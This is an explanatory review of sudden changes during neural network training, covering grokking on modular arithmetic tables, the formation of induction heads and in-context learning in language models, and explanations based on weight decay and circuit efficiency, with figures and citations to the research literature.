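# Sudden changes during neural network training: induction heads, grokking and their relation to emergence with scale

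## Background and the first report of grokking (January 2022)

A neural network uses many adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Training changes the weights a little at a time to bring the outputs closer to the right ones, and performance usually improves about as gradually. But some abilities show no sign of developing for thousands of updates, then appear within a fairly short stretch of the same training run. Two reports from early 2022 drew attention to such jumps. In January, a team working mostly at OpenAI described small networks that memorised part of an arithmetic table and only much later gave right answers for the rest, a pattern the team named grokking. In March, another group described a jump in how well language models use the text they are given. Researchers often call a plateau followed by rapid improvement a phase change. The term comes from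 physics, where it covers freezing and boiling, but here it describes the shape of a curve and does not prove that anything like a physical transition causes it.

An ability can appear suddenly at some point during one training run, or it can appear only in networks above a certain size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) is about size. It calls an ability "emergent" if performance stays near random guessing in smaller models and rises well above it past some threshold of scale. The two kinds of jump are easy to confuse, and their plots look alike, but the points in a plot over training time all come from one network at different moments, while each point in a plot over size is a separate network with its own training run. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical text on deep learning, also distinguishes them: "Scale is not the only axis along which an ability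 can emerge." Its standard example of a jump over training time is grokking.

### Filling in a table

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) gave a small network a random part of a table and tested whether it could fill in the rest. The table was like a school multiplication table, in that it listed the result of combining every pair of inputs by some rule. They tried about a dozen rules, including addition modulo 97, in which the numbers run from 0 to 96 and then start again from 0. The others included division, several polynomials and the composition of permutations.

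Each equation reached the network as five tokens, the units of text that a language model reads: the first number, the operation sign, the second number, the equals sign and the answer. Every number was an arbitrary symbol. Nothing in the input indicated that 12 comes after 11, or even that the symbols stood for numbers, so the network could learn about them only from the equations. Some rules that look different to a person are therefore equivalent for the network. Every nonzero number modulo 97 is a power of one particular number, and dividing two powers subtracts their exponents, so renaming the symbols turns division modulo 97 into subtraction modulo 96. Power and colleagues did find that subtraction and division needed about the same amount of data.

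The network learns from some of the equations, called the training set, and is tested on the rest. A network that has only memorised its training equations scores 100% on them but about 1% on the held-out ones, because there are 97 possible answers. A network that generalises gets the held-out equations right as well. When Power and colleagues swapped the answers of up to 3,000 training equations at random, the networks still reached 100% on the training set, which means they had memorised the wrong answers too. Perfect training accuracy is therefore not evidence that a network has found the rule.

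The network was a small transformer, the design behind current language models. It had two layers, four attention heads in each layer, and about 400,000 weights, not counting those that encode the symbols. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for every token position, and each layer adds something to those lists. An attention head copies information from earlier positions to the current one, and the weights determine how much it copies from each. A second kind of component then processes each position separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, describes this as a division of labour between moving information and transforming it. In the table task, the network gives its answer at the equals sign, so the attention heads have to bring both numbers to that position before the network can combine them.

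At each training step, the network answers a batch of training equations, 512 of them in most of these experiments, and an algorithm called the optimiser adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the right answer, averaged over the batch. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Spreading the probability evenly over 97 answers gives a loss of about 4.6 nats, and giving the right answer a probability of 90% gives a loss of about 0.1. Accuracy is a cruder measure, because it counts only how often the right answer had the highest probability. One pass through the whole training set is an epoch. In most of the experiments, each step also shrank every weight by about a thousandth. This is weight decay, a penalty on large weights and one form of regularisation, the general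 name for methods that push training towards simpler solutions.

Researchers usually save copies of the weights during training. Each copy, called a checkpoint, lets them later examine the network as it was at that point.

The timing of grokking can also depend heavily on chance, so the timing in any single run is weak evidence. A number called the seed determines the random starting weights and the order of the batches. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained a simpler network without attention heads on a fifth of the addition table five times, changing only the seed. Every run had fitted the training set by step 2,000. Held-out accuracy reached 99% at steps 22,000, 28,000, 34,000 and 212,000 in four of the runs, but the fifth did not reach that level within 400,000 steps.

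### Division modulo 97

The discovery was an accident. MIT Technology Review's *Large language models can do jaw-dropping things. But nobody knows exactly why* (2024) reports that Yuri Burda and Harri Edwards, two of the OpenAI researchers, left some arithmetic experiments running for days when they had meant to run them for hours. Alethea Power, who led the team, told a conference that "we got lucky", and "by lucky, I mean forgetful". According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member had gone on vacation without stopping the run. The name comes from the science-fiction writer Robert Heinlein, who coined "grok" for an understanding so thorough that the observer merges with the thing observed. It suggests more than the team measured, which was delayed generalisation.

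The best-known run used division modulo 97. Excluding division by zero, the full table has 97 × 96 = 9,312 equations, and the network trained on half of them. It got nearly all of its training equations right before step 1,000. On the held-out half, its accuracy was barely better than guessing until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. With 512 equations per batch, each pass through the 4,656 training equations took about nine steps, so the network had seen each equation about 11,000 times before it generalised much, and about 110,000 times by step 1,000,000.

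The length of the delay depends on whether one measures to the beginning or the end of the rise, and the paper is not quite consistent about it. According to its main text, the rise begins after 1,000 times as many steps as the network takes to fit its training set. The step counts given with the plot suggest that the rise begins after somewhat more than 100 times as many steps and ends after more than 1,000 times as many.

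Held-out loss rose from about step 100 to about step 100,000 before falling. Held-out accuracy was flat for most of that period, so the network must have been assigning less and less probability to the right answers, as happens when a network grows more confident in wrong ones. Practitioners call this pattern overfitting and usually stop training when they see it. Anyone who had done so here would have stopped within about the first thousand steps and concluded that the network could not learn division.

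### Late, or sudden?

The plot of this run has a logarithmic horizontal axis, on which each factor of ten takes up the same width. The stretch from step 100,000 to step 1,000,000 gets no more room than the stretch from 100 to 1,000, although it contains a thousand times as many steps. Here is where the milestones fall on the two kinds of axis, if both end at step 1,000,000 and the logarithmic one begins at step 1:

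| Step | What has happened | Place on a logarithmic axis | Place on a linear axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | training equations nearly all right | 50% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | held-out accuracy begins to rise clearly | 83% | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | held-out equations nearly all right | 100% | 100% |

On the logarithmic axis, the rise looks like a cliff near the right-hand edge. On a linear axis, the training curve would shoot up at the far left, the plateau would fill the first tenth of the plot, and the climb would take up as much as the remaining nine tenths. The reported step counts give only the start and end of the climb, so its steepest part may have been much shorter. Still, the run is strong evidence that generalisation can come late, but rather weak evidence that it comes suddenly. Wei acknowledges in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that critics have raised the same objection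 about logarithmic axes to plots of ability against model size.

How late a change comes and how sudden it is can be measured separately. In *Measuring Sharpness in Grokking*, Miller, Gleeson and colleagues (2024) fitted the same type of S-shaped curve to training accuracy and to held-out accuracy, then recorded when each curve passed its midpoint and how steep it was there. They used two toy settings. One was a linear model simple enough to describe with equations. The other was a small network that had to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, where the researchers lengthened the delay by adding useless random bits to the input. In both settings, a longer delay went with a gentler rise. Two toy problems can't establish a general law, but they show that a long delay doesn't imply a sudden rise.

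A jump can also remain abrupt when the horizontal axis is changed. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), which studies how a language model acquires syntax, replots its jump against the weights' distance from their starting point, their overall size and the length of the path they have travelled. The jump is abrupt in all three plots, so it is unlikely that the optimiser had simply begun taking larger steps.

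Chance accuracy with 97 possible answers is about 1%, so the 19.9% held-out accuracy that Manir and Rupa describe as near chance, on the plateau before the rise in a baseline run, is well above it. The likely reason is that their network adds together the codes for the two numbers and so cannot distinguish 3 + 5 from 5 + 3. With a fifth of the table in the training set, about a fifth of the held-out sums also appear there with the same two numbers in reverse order, and a network that has only memorised the training set gets those right.

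### Less data, longer waits

The delay depends heavily on how much of the table the network is trained on. Power and colleagues measured this on S5, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects, where combining two elements means carrying out one rearrangement after the other. The table has 14,400 entries. For each training fraction, they took the median number of steps, over seven seeds, needed to reach 99% accuracy on the held-out entries. For training fractions between 25% and 30%, removing one percentage point of the table, or 144 equations, raised that median by 40 to 50%.

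These increases compound, so going from 30% of the table down to 25%, a loss of 720 equations, multiplies the time to generalise by between 1.4⁵ and 1.5⁵, or about 5.4 to 7.6. The time to fit the training set stayed between 1,000 and 10,000 steps over the same range and if anything fell slightly, so the gap between memorisation and generalisation widens because generalisation happens later.

The effect of data is this steep only when there is barely enough of it. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (Kataria, 2026) studied a wider range, from 30% to 97% of the table, with simpler networks learning modular addition and division. Across 297 runs that grokked, doubling the data cut the time to generalisation about fourfold. If that trend held below 30%, generalisation would take only about 1.5 times as long with 25% of the table as with 30%. The two results do not conflict,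 because the tasks and networks differ, but a single rule of thumb for the effect of data would not fit both.

With larger training sets, the two accuracy curves move together and the delay mostly disappears. Power and colleagues call late generalisation typical of all their operations, but only when the training set was close to the smallest from which the network generalised within the allotted steps. Google's PAIR research group likewise calls grokking "a contingent phenomenon" that disappears when the model size, weight decay or amount of data changes.

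On S5, with 100,000 steps allowed, weight decay more than halved the amount of data the network needed compared with most of the other training variants, which included random noise in the updates and different learning rates. Pulling the weights back towards their starting values instead of towards zero also helped, but less. Power and colleagues concluded that a preference for small weights explains only part of the benefit.

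The famous division run, however, used no weight decay. According to the paper's appendix, the team switched it off and raised the limit to a million steps to emphasise how late generalisation can begin. The delay in the best-known plot therefore comes from a deliberate choice of setting. The run also shows that a network can generalise late without any explicit penalty on its weights.

The network did not generalise at all on some rules. With x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, it only memorised its training examples, even when they made up 95% of the table. Training on this rule was limited to 100,000 steps, about the point at which the division run had only begun to improve, so accuracy might have risen later. Among the other rules, those that give the same result when the two numbers are swapped, such as addition, tended to need less data than similar rules in which the order matters.

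All these experiments used one size of network, so they show when an ability appears but not how large a network must be to have it. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) also varied the size, training two-layer transformers of many widths on half of the modular division table, with ten seeds for each size. The smallest networks learned neither the training equations nor the held-out ones. Somewhat larger networks learned the held-out equations without delay in at least one of the ten runs. Only networks above a second, larger threshold memorised first and generalised later in every run. A network can therefore learn division at a smaller size than it needs to show the delay reliably. For the primes 193, 197 and 199, whose tables supply about four times as many training equations as the table for 97, no size they tried produced a delay in all ten runs.

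## Induction heads and the sudden gain in in-context learning (March 2022 to 2026)

The networks that grokked were trained repeatedly on the same few thousand equations. A language model is usually trained on each passage of text only once, which leaves little room for memorising first and generalising much later, but its abilities can still jump. In March 2022, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic reported a sudden gain in in-context learning early in the training of every model they studied that had more than one layer. Their paper, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, linked the gain to one kind of attention head.

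The models suddenly got better at in-context learning, which means using the prompt to improve predictions without changing any weights. Olsson and colleagues used the term to mean that a model predicts a text better as it processes more of it. Many other researchers use it to mean few-shot learning, in which the prompt contains a few worked examples of a task and the model has to do the next one. Later work found that different attention heads matter for these two kinds of in-context learning.

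### Completing a pattern with two heads

Suppose a story has mentioned "Mr Dursley" and the text now breaks off after "Mr D". The model splits the surname into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the right continuation is "urs". Two attention heads in different layers can find it:

1. At every position, a previous-token head copies in the identity of the token just before. The list of numbers at the first "urs" now records that "D" came before it.
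2. At the final "D", the induction head in a later layer compares the current token with these records. The first "urs" matches, because its recorded predecessor is "D".
3. The induction head copies "urs" from that position and raises its probability as the next token.

The same steps then produce "ley". The rule works for any two tokens, even if they never occurred together in training, so it is not a stored table of common word pairs.

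In step 2, the head compares a query, computed from the current position, with a key computed from each earlier position. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that position. In an ordinary one-layer model, the key at the first "urs" contains nothing about "D", because no earlier layer has put that information there. A head could match the current "D" with the earlier "D", but it would then copy "D" and not the token after it. *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer would have to be exponentially larger to solve the task than a two-layer one, which needs only one head in each layer.

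Large models are hard to analyse weight by weight, so Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what they do. They gave each model a sequence of random tokens twice in a row, so that knowledge of English wouldn't help. During the repeat, an induction head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and makes the model more likely to predict it. This definition doesn't specify how the heads work together, and in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, the team saw signs of a different arrangement, in which the first head passes on the position of the earlier "D" and the second attends one place further along.

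### The window from 2.5 to 5 billion tokens

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 transformers, from one-layer models to a 40-layer model with 13 billion weights, and tracked an in-context learning score during training. The score is the average loss at the 500th token of a text minus the average loss at the 50th. It is negative when the 500th token is easier to predict than the 50th, and its size measures how much the extra 450 tokens of context help.

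Until about 2.5 billion tokens of training, the size of the score was below 0.15 nats. By about 5 billion it was roughly 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of training in models of very different sizes. A difference of 0.4 nats means the typical (geometric mean) probability of the correct token was about 1.5 times as high at position 500 as at position 50. Before the change, the factor was below 1.2. The choice of 50 and 500 was somewhat arbitrary, but other positions gave the same result. After the change, predictions kept improving beyond about the 50th token, where they had largely stopped improving before.

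Induction heads appeared in the same window. The one-layer models formed none and never gained much in-context learning. In the other models, the overall loss curve also showed a small bump, where the loss fell more steeply than just before and after. That curve averages over every kind of token, so a visible bump indicates a widespread change in predictions. The window did not coincide with any scheduled change in the learning rate or weight decay, and some small models trained on a different dataset went through the same transition.

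The rise is quick compared with a large model's full training run, of which the window covers perhaps 1 to 2%. But the window is about as long as the plateau before it, which lasted about 2.5 billion tokens.

The team compared the models' predictions for the first paragraph of *Harry Potter* from before and after the window. Most of the differences involved repeated text. The models became much better at predicting "leys" in a later "The Dursleys", but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before and the models now predicted "D" again. An induction head would produce this error, which a general improvement in language modelling would be very unlikely to cause.

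### Does the circuit cause the gain?

Two things that appear together may still have a common cause, so Olsson and colleagues also changed the architecture to make induction easier. In their "smeared key" models, each head could mix the key at one position with the key at the position before:

new key at position j = σ(α) · kⱼ + (1 − σ(α)) · kⱼ₋₁

Here kⱼ is the ordinary key at position j, α is a number that each head learns, and σ maps α to a fraction between 0 and 1. The key at the first "urs" can include "D" without using an earlier layer. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and in models with two or more layers the gain came earlier than usual.

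Barez and colleagues point out that this is evidence about how the circuit forms, which removing heads from a finished model can't provide. The change isn't specific to this circuit, though, since it helps with any computation that uses a token's predecessor. Olsson and colleagues concluded only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large gain in in-context learning, and that bigger models may have other mechanisms as well.

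They also removed individual heads at test time, more than 50,000 times in all. In small models made only of attention layers, nearly all in-context learning depended on the induction heads, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. In small models that also had MLPs, the components that process each position separately, the result was harder to interpret because the two kinds of component interact. The team had no such removals for its full-scale models. It graded its own evidence as follows:

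| Claim about induction heads | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | strong, causal | strong, causal | medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | strong, causal | medium, causal | medium, correlational |

For large models, then, the evidence that induction heads account for the gain in in-context learning is mainly that the two appear at about the same time. The team had only about 15 checkpoints for each model, and separate changes can easily fall between the same two checkpoints. The heads and the gain could also have a common cause. If this is the period when a model learns to combine the work of different layers, induction heads and several other mechanisms might become possible at once. The in-context learning score stays flat afterwards, but that does not rule out new mechanisms.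 Predictions at the 50th token keep improving during training, and predictions later in the text may need new mechanisms to keep a constant lead over them. Each of the 34 models was also trained only once.

The team found induction heads in its 13-billion-weight model that did more than copy text literally. One attended to the corresponding words when the same sentence appeared in English, French and German. Another, given a list of two-word phrases with labels such as "month and animal: 0", put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. These examples make it plausible that induction heads account for much of the in-context learning in large models, but a few chosen heads aren't enough to determine how much.

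### Why the heads form abruptly

One popular explanation is that the previous-token head and the induction head are useful only together. In text made of random tokens with one repeated stretch, a previous-token head alone can't improve any prediction, because a random token gives no information about the next one, and an induction head alone has no record of predecessors to match. Training adjusts a weight more when doing so would lower the loss more, so at first it barely changes either head. Once a faint version of one exists, improving the other helps slightly, which in turn increases the benefit of improving the first. For real language models, this explanation is still a conjecture.

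A small calculation illustrates the feedback, though it does not model any actual transformer. Let a and b be the strengths of the two heads, and let the loss be (1 − ab)²/2, which is lowest when ab = 1. Under continuous gradient descent, a grows at the rate b(1 − ab) and b at the rate a(1 − ab), so each head grows in proportion to the strength of the other. If they start equal, they stay equal, and their product p = ab changes at the rate 2p(1 − p). This is the equation of the logistic curve, which is S-shaped.

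The table gives the time the product takes to reach 0.1, and then the further time to reach 0.9. It includes the same calculation for a single component and for a product of three:

| Components | Starting strength of each | Wait until 0.1 | Climb from 0.1 to 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| one | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2.2 |
| two | 0.01 | 3.5 | 2.2 |
| two | 0.001 | 5.8 | 2.2 |
| three | 0.01 | 98 | 2.0 |

The climb takes about the same time in every row. When the components depend on each other, a plateau comes before the climb, and a third component or a weaker start makes the plateau longer. Nothing in the calculation changes when the climb begins. Some researchers explain grokking as the same kind of jump, delayed because a small training set lets the network memorise first.

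Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, tested the idea in small two-layer transformers without MLPs. Each input contained two labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by an image of one of the two characters for the network to label. The labels changed at random from one input to the next, so the network could find the answer only in the input itself. For a long time it guessed between the two labels and was right half the time. Then its accuracy rose to 99.99% as induction heads formed.

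The researchers repeated the training with parts of the circuit clamped, meaning held at their finished values from the first step. A phase change still occurred when they supplied a perfect previous-token attention pattern. When they clamped everything except the copying of the label to the output, the loss fell smoothly from the start, as with the single component in the table. They concluded that three parts interact: the first-layer head that carries information forward, the matching of queries to keys, and the copying. In this task, adding more possible labels or more characters delayed the jump. More labels slowed the copying but not the matching, and more characters did the reverse. Most earlier explanations, by contrast, had treated copying as easy.

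Barez and colleagues cite this work for a different explanation, in which many heads develop gradually and together produce the sharp jump. The experiments do not support that as the main cause, because the phase change still occurred, somewhat later, when Singh and colleagues trained networks with only one active head in the second layer. With all eight heads active, their contributions did add up. The strongest head reached 98% accuracy on its own, yet removing it from the full network lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, because the others made up for it. Such redundancy is a problem for any study that removes heads one at a time, since a head can look unimportant only because others can replace it.

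### What sets the date

If feedback between components causes the jump, it needs no special event in the training data. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) estimated how much each training passage had strengthened particular induction heads in four small Pythia models (14 to 160 million weights). They then retrained the models after removing or duplicating the most influential passages, up to a tenth of the total. The heads formed later when these passages were removed and earlier when they were duplicated, while doing the same to random passages made almost no difference. The influential passages were highly repetitive and included XML, LaTeX, program code and meaningless repeated strings.

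These passages were spread evenly through training. Influential passages from well before or after the window worked as well as those from inside it, and the heads kept strengthening even when the researchers ignored 95% of the passages in the window. Chen and colleagues describe this as steady accumulation, with repetitive text shortening the wait, which is what we would expect from the toy calculation.

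In these experiments, in-context learning also rose and fell with the induction heads, and the researchers present this as direct causal evidence for the link that Olsson's team proposed. It is better evidence than timing alone, but they acknowledge that a hidden common cause is still possible. For example, repetitive text might also strengthen other mechanisms that use distant context.

The date turns out to be fairly predictable from the training set-up. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, varied the number of texts in each batch, B, and the length of each text in tokens, C. They found that the heads begin to form at about this step:

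U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

Doubling the batch size therefore cuts the number of steps by about 23%, and doubling the text length cuts it by about 35%. The total number of tokens still goes up, because each step processes twice as many. Across models with 50 million to 7 billion weights, model size made no significant difference. Predicted and observed token counts had a correlation of 0.986, but this is weak evidence for the formula. Both counts include the number of tokens per step, which varied enormously between runs, so even a poor formula would have produced a high correlation. Repeated runs with three seeds did give similar timings.

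Whether induction heads form depends on the training text. Aoyama and colleagues generated artificial text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. Reliability mattered more than frequency. When the same token followed only 10% of the time, no induction heads formed, however often tokens recurred.

For the Pythia models, which train on 1,024 texts of 2,048 tokens at each step, the formula puts the start of the rise near step 390, or 0.8 billion tokens. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) reports a much later date for the Pythia model with a billion weights, in which the circuit had formed by about 6 billion tokens. The study counts a circuit as formed when at least three heads pass a threshold for induction-like attention. OLMo and OLMoE, which were trained on another collection of web text, reached that point by 23 and 20 billion tokens respectively.

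Gaps between the checkpoints explain much of the difference. The Pythia comparison has no checkpoint between 1.1 and 6.3 billion tokens, but a separate calibration in the same paper used a checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens (step 1,000), where at least one head was already well above the threshold. Two of the three heads in OLMo's final circuit had passed the threshold by 10 billion tokens. OLMoE's first public checkpoint is at 20 billion tokens, so its heads may have formed at any time before that. The figures are upper limits on when the heads formed, and weak evidence that the choice of text affected the timing.

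### Few-shot learning and the later life of the heads

The claim that induction heads drive in-context learning has held up less well for few-shot tasks. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes which task the examples demonstrate. To find function-vector heads, they averaged a head's output over many correct prompts for one task, such as giving the opposite of a word. They then inserted the average into prompts with scrambled answers and measured how much it raised the probability of the correct answer.

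Some heads score fairly high on both tests, which had confused earlier comparisons. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed each kind of head while sparing the strongest heads of the other kind, in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. In models with more than a billion weights, removing induction heads hurt few-shot accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads hurt it badly. They also measured the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models above 345 million weights, removing induction heads affected this score more than removing function-vector heads did, though the gap shrank as models grew. The two results are compatible with those of Olsson's team, who found a sudden gain in this score, which is different from the ability to learn a task from examples.

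In the Pythia models, induction heads formed abruptly around step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually until the end of training. Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about the time the induction heads formed and then kept climbing slowly. Many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads, but the researchers found none that changed in the opposite direction. They suggest that the simpler induction mechanism helps a model learn the more complex one. They did not block induction heads during training to see whether function-vector heads would still form, which would test this idea directly.

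Induction heads do not all keep their role either. Of the heads in Xu's three models that passed the threshold when the circuit first formed or at the end of training, only about a third passed it both times. OLMo's circuit changed only by gaining heads, but in Pythia and OLMoE some of the strongest early heads lost the induction pattern. Those in Pythia came to attend mostly to the first token of the text, and removing them at the end of training no longer hurt induction. One in OLMoE came to attend to earlier occurrences of the current token, but removing it still lowered accuracy by 3.1 percentage points on a test where the full model scored only 4 to 5%. A head can therefore fail the usual test for induction and still contribute to it. Each model had a single training run, so what happened to any particular head may be due to the random seed.

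## What happens inside a network that groks (August 2022 to 2026)

Induction heads are a small part of what a language model computes. A network that groks an arithmetic table has only one task, so researchers can hope to work out its whole method. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) did this for addition modulo 113 in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They then used what they had learned from the trained network to look for signs of the method earlier in training.

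Their transformer had one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP of 512 neurons. They trained it for 40,000 epochs on a random 30% of the table's 12,769 pairs. Each epoch was a single step on the whole training set. They set weight decay to 1, which at their learning rate shrank each weight by a thousandth per step. The network soon fitted its training set but took about 10,000 epochs to get nearly all the held-out pairs right.

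### Addition as rotation

The trained network adds numbers by adding angles. It turns the number a into the angle 2πka/113, where k is a whole number called a frequency. With k = 14, counting up by one turns the angle by 14/113 of a circle, or about 44.6°. After 113 steps the angle is back where it started, as addition modulo 113 requires. The number 50 becomes 70.1° and 80 becomes 328.1°. Their sum is 398.2°, the same direction as 38.2°, which is the angle for 17, the correct answer to 50 + 80 modulo 113.

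The computation has three steps:

1. The code for each number contains the cosine and sine of its angle at a few frequencies.
2. The attention heads and the MLP combine the two numbers, using cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y and the matching rule for sines.
3. For every candidate answer c, the output weights compute cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113) at each frequency and add up the results.

The main network used the frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The right answer, 17, makes every cosine equal to 1, so with equal weights its total score is 5. A single frequency barely separates it from some wrong answers. At k = 14, the wrong answer 25 scores 0.998 against 1 for 17, because their angles are about 3° apart. At the other four frequencies, 25 scores −0.990, 0.819, 0.986 and −0.418, for a total of about 1.4 across all five. The network would have to multiply the scores by about 3,000 to make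 17 a hundred times as probable as 25 with the first frequency alone, but only by about 1.3 with all five.

Networks trained from four other seeds used the same method with three or four frequencies each, mostly different ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how frequencies are selected in a simpler network without attention. Each neuron starts with a random mixture of all frequencies, which compete as they grow. The frequency that comes to dominate usually starts out strong, with input and output weights that are already nearly aligned.

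The evidence for the method is strong because Nanda and colleagues tested it by changing the network. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the five lowered the loss by 70%, so the rest was slightly harmful noise. When the team removed the corresponding sines and cosines from the MLP's output, the loss rose to 5.27 nats, higher than the 4.73 nats from assigning equal probability to all 113 answers.

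### Three phases

Knowing the five frequencies, the team could follow the circuit through training, before it had any visible effect on held-out answers. They defined two progress measures, meaning quantities that change smoothly before a sudden change in behaviour and are causally linked to it:

- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five key frequencies remain in the output. It is low if the circuit can do the task by itself.
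- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training set when the five key frequencies are missing. It is low if the network can still answer from memory, and high if it depends on the circuit.

| Phase | Epochs | Training loss | Held-out loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0 to 1,400 | falls | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | flat | flat, high | begins to fall | rises |
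| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | low | drops | keeps falling | levels off |

During circuit formation, the network gets every training pair right but relies less on memory and more on the circuit. Held-out loss stays high because the memorised part still gives confident wrong answers to new pairs, which outweigh the circuit's output. During cleanup, weight decay removes the memorised part and held-out loss drops. Generalisation looked sudden in this run only because the accuracy curve did not show about 8,000 epochs of gradual progress. The other four seeds went through the same phases. All five runs had finished memorising by about epoch 1,400, but the later phases came at different times.

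Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures have serious limits as a way to warn of sudden changes. Computing them requires knowing the algorithm the network eventually learns. Taking the largest excluded loss over all 56 possible frequencies makes it unnecessary to know which five matter, but you still have to know that the network works with frequencies. The measures also apply only to small networks on this one task, and they don't predict when the change will come.

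### A phase change with limited data

In August 2022, Nanda and his co-author on the paper, Tom Lieberum, had proposed that phase changes appear as grokking when data are limited and training includes regularisation. On this view, the feedback that may delay induction heads also delays the general solution. The network memorises first because memorising does not depend on that feedback. Regularisation then favours the general solution because it is simpler.

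Nanda and colleagues tested the role of data by training a one-layer transformer to add two five-digit numbers. They used fresh pairs at every step, and with about 10 billion possible pairs, the network almost never saw one twice. Training and held-out loss fell together, in several drops, as the network learned the six digits of the answer at different times. When the researchers gave it only 700 examples, it fitted those first and generalised later. Those examples were such a small share of the possible pairs that the network can't have generalised by filling small gaps in a nearly complete table.

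The same pattern appeared in a task that required continuing a repeated stretch of random tokens. When the network trained on fresh data, the loss dropped suddenly as induction heads formed, whereas training on 512 examples led to grokking. The same task can therefore produce either of the jumps reported in 2022, depending on the amount of data. This is good evidence for the part of the thesis about data, but it is much less clear whether regularisation is necessary.

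### Is weight decay necessary?

Nanda and colleagues' networks never generalised on modular addition without regularisation. Excluded loss did not rise either, which suggests that the circuit never formed. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, worked in place of weight decay, but a penalty on the absolute size of the weights did not. However, Power and colleagues' best-known run had grokked without weight decay.

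Later experiments show that weight decay usually makes grokking faster and more likely, up to a point. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a transformer with about 12,000 weights was trained on addition modulo 10. It generalised in 20% of runs without weight decay, in 90% at a setting of 0.1 and in none at 1.0. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports that none of five runs without weight decay generalised within 15,000 epochs. Such failures are weak evidence that weight decay is necessary, because the division run of Power and colleagues needed far longer. *Small Enough to Know Everything* (Ootani, 2026) reports that changing only the floating-point environment, which affects how the computer rounds numbers, reverses the outcome of a run for 16 to 19% of seeds.

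Prieto and colleagues showed in 2025 that rounding errors in converting scores to probabilities can prevent grokking in unregularised runs, according to *To Grok Grokking* (Xu, Vardi and Safran, 2026). These errors can stop training once a network has become very confident about its training examples, even if it would otherwise have generalised later.

Weight decay may matter less once a network has generalised. In *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* (2026), removing it after grokking lowered accuracy by only 0.009. This shows that the solution can persist without weight decay, but doesn't show that it would have formed without it. However, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) describes a network that grokked without weight decay while its weights kept growing, and then lost the ability to generalise. In a related experiment in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks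 during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026), the collapse came at around 10 million steps and was much milder with a little weight decay.

### Cheaper circuits

Weight decay would favour the general solution if that solution needed smaller weights. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, call a circuit efficient if it produces large scores from small weights. The weight decay penalty grows with the square of the weights' overall size, so a circuit that produces the same scores with weights half the size incurs a quarter of the penalty.

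A memorising circuit has to store each training equation, so it needs larger weights as the training set grows, while the general circuit does not. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and training gradually shifts towards it. If the general circuit is also slower to learn, the network groks, memorising first and generalising later.

Varma and colleagues confirmed the difference by training some networks on random answers, which the networks could only memorise. These networks needed larger weights to produce the same scores as the training set grew, while networks that had generalised did not. The researchers also predicted that a network could "ungrok", and tested this by taking networks that had learned modular addition from the full table and continuing to train them on a small part of it. When that part was below a critical size, held-out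 accuracy fell to nearly zero. The critical size was the same for every strength of weight decay they tried. This is impressive evidence, because few people would have expected training on correct examples to undo a correct solution.

A second prediction, that networks near the critical size might stop at middling accuracy, has weaker support. At least 6 of 200 runs clearly did so, but the theory only allowed this outcome and did not require it. An earlier result may also conflict with the theory. For addition modulo 53, Nanda and colleagues' networks did not generalise during training at weight decay 1 but did at 5. If the strength of weight decay affects only the speed of generalisation, the networks at weight decay 1 should have generalised eventually, but the experiment was too short to test this.

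### From fixed features to learned ones

Varma and colleagues acknowledge that their theory does not explain grokking without weight decay. They suspect that gradient descent itself also favors efficient circuits, but less strongly than weight decay does. In *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) instead propose that the cause is how quickly a network changes its features, the quantities its inner layers compute from the input.

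A two-layer network trained on addition modulo 23 with plain gradient descent and no weight decay grokked while the overall size of its weights increased. Shrinking weights therefore can't be a general explanation of grokking.

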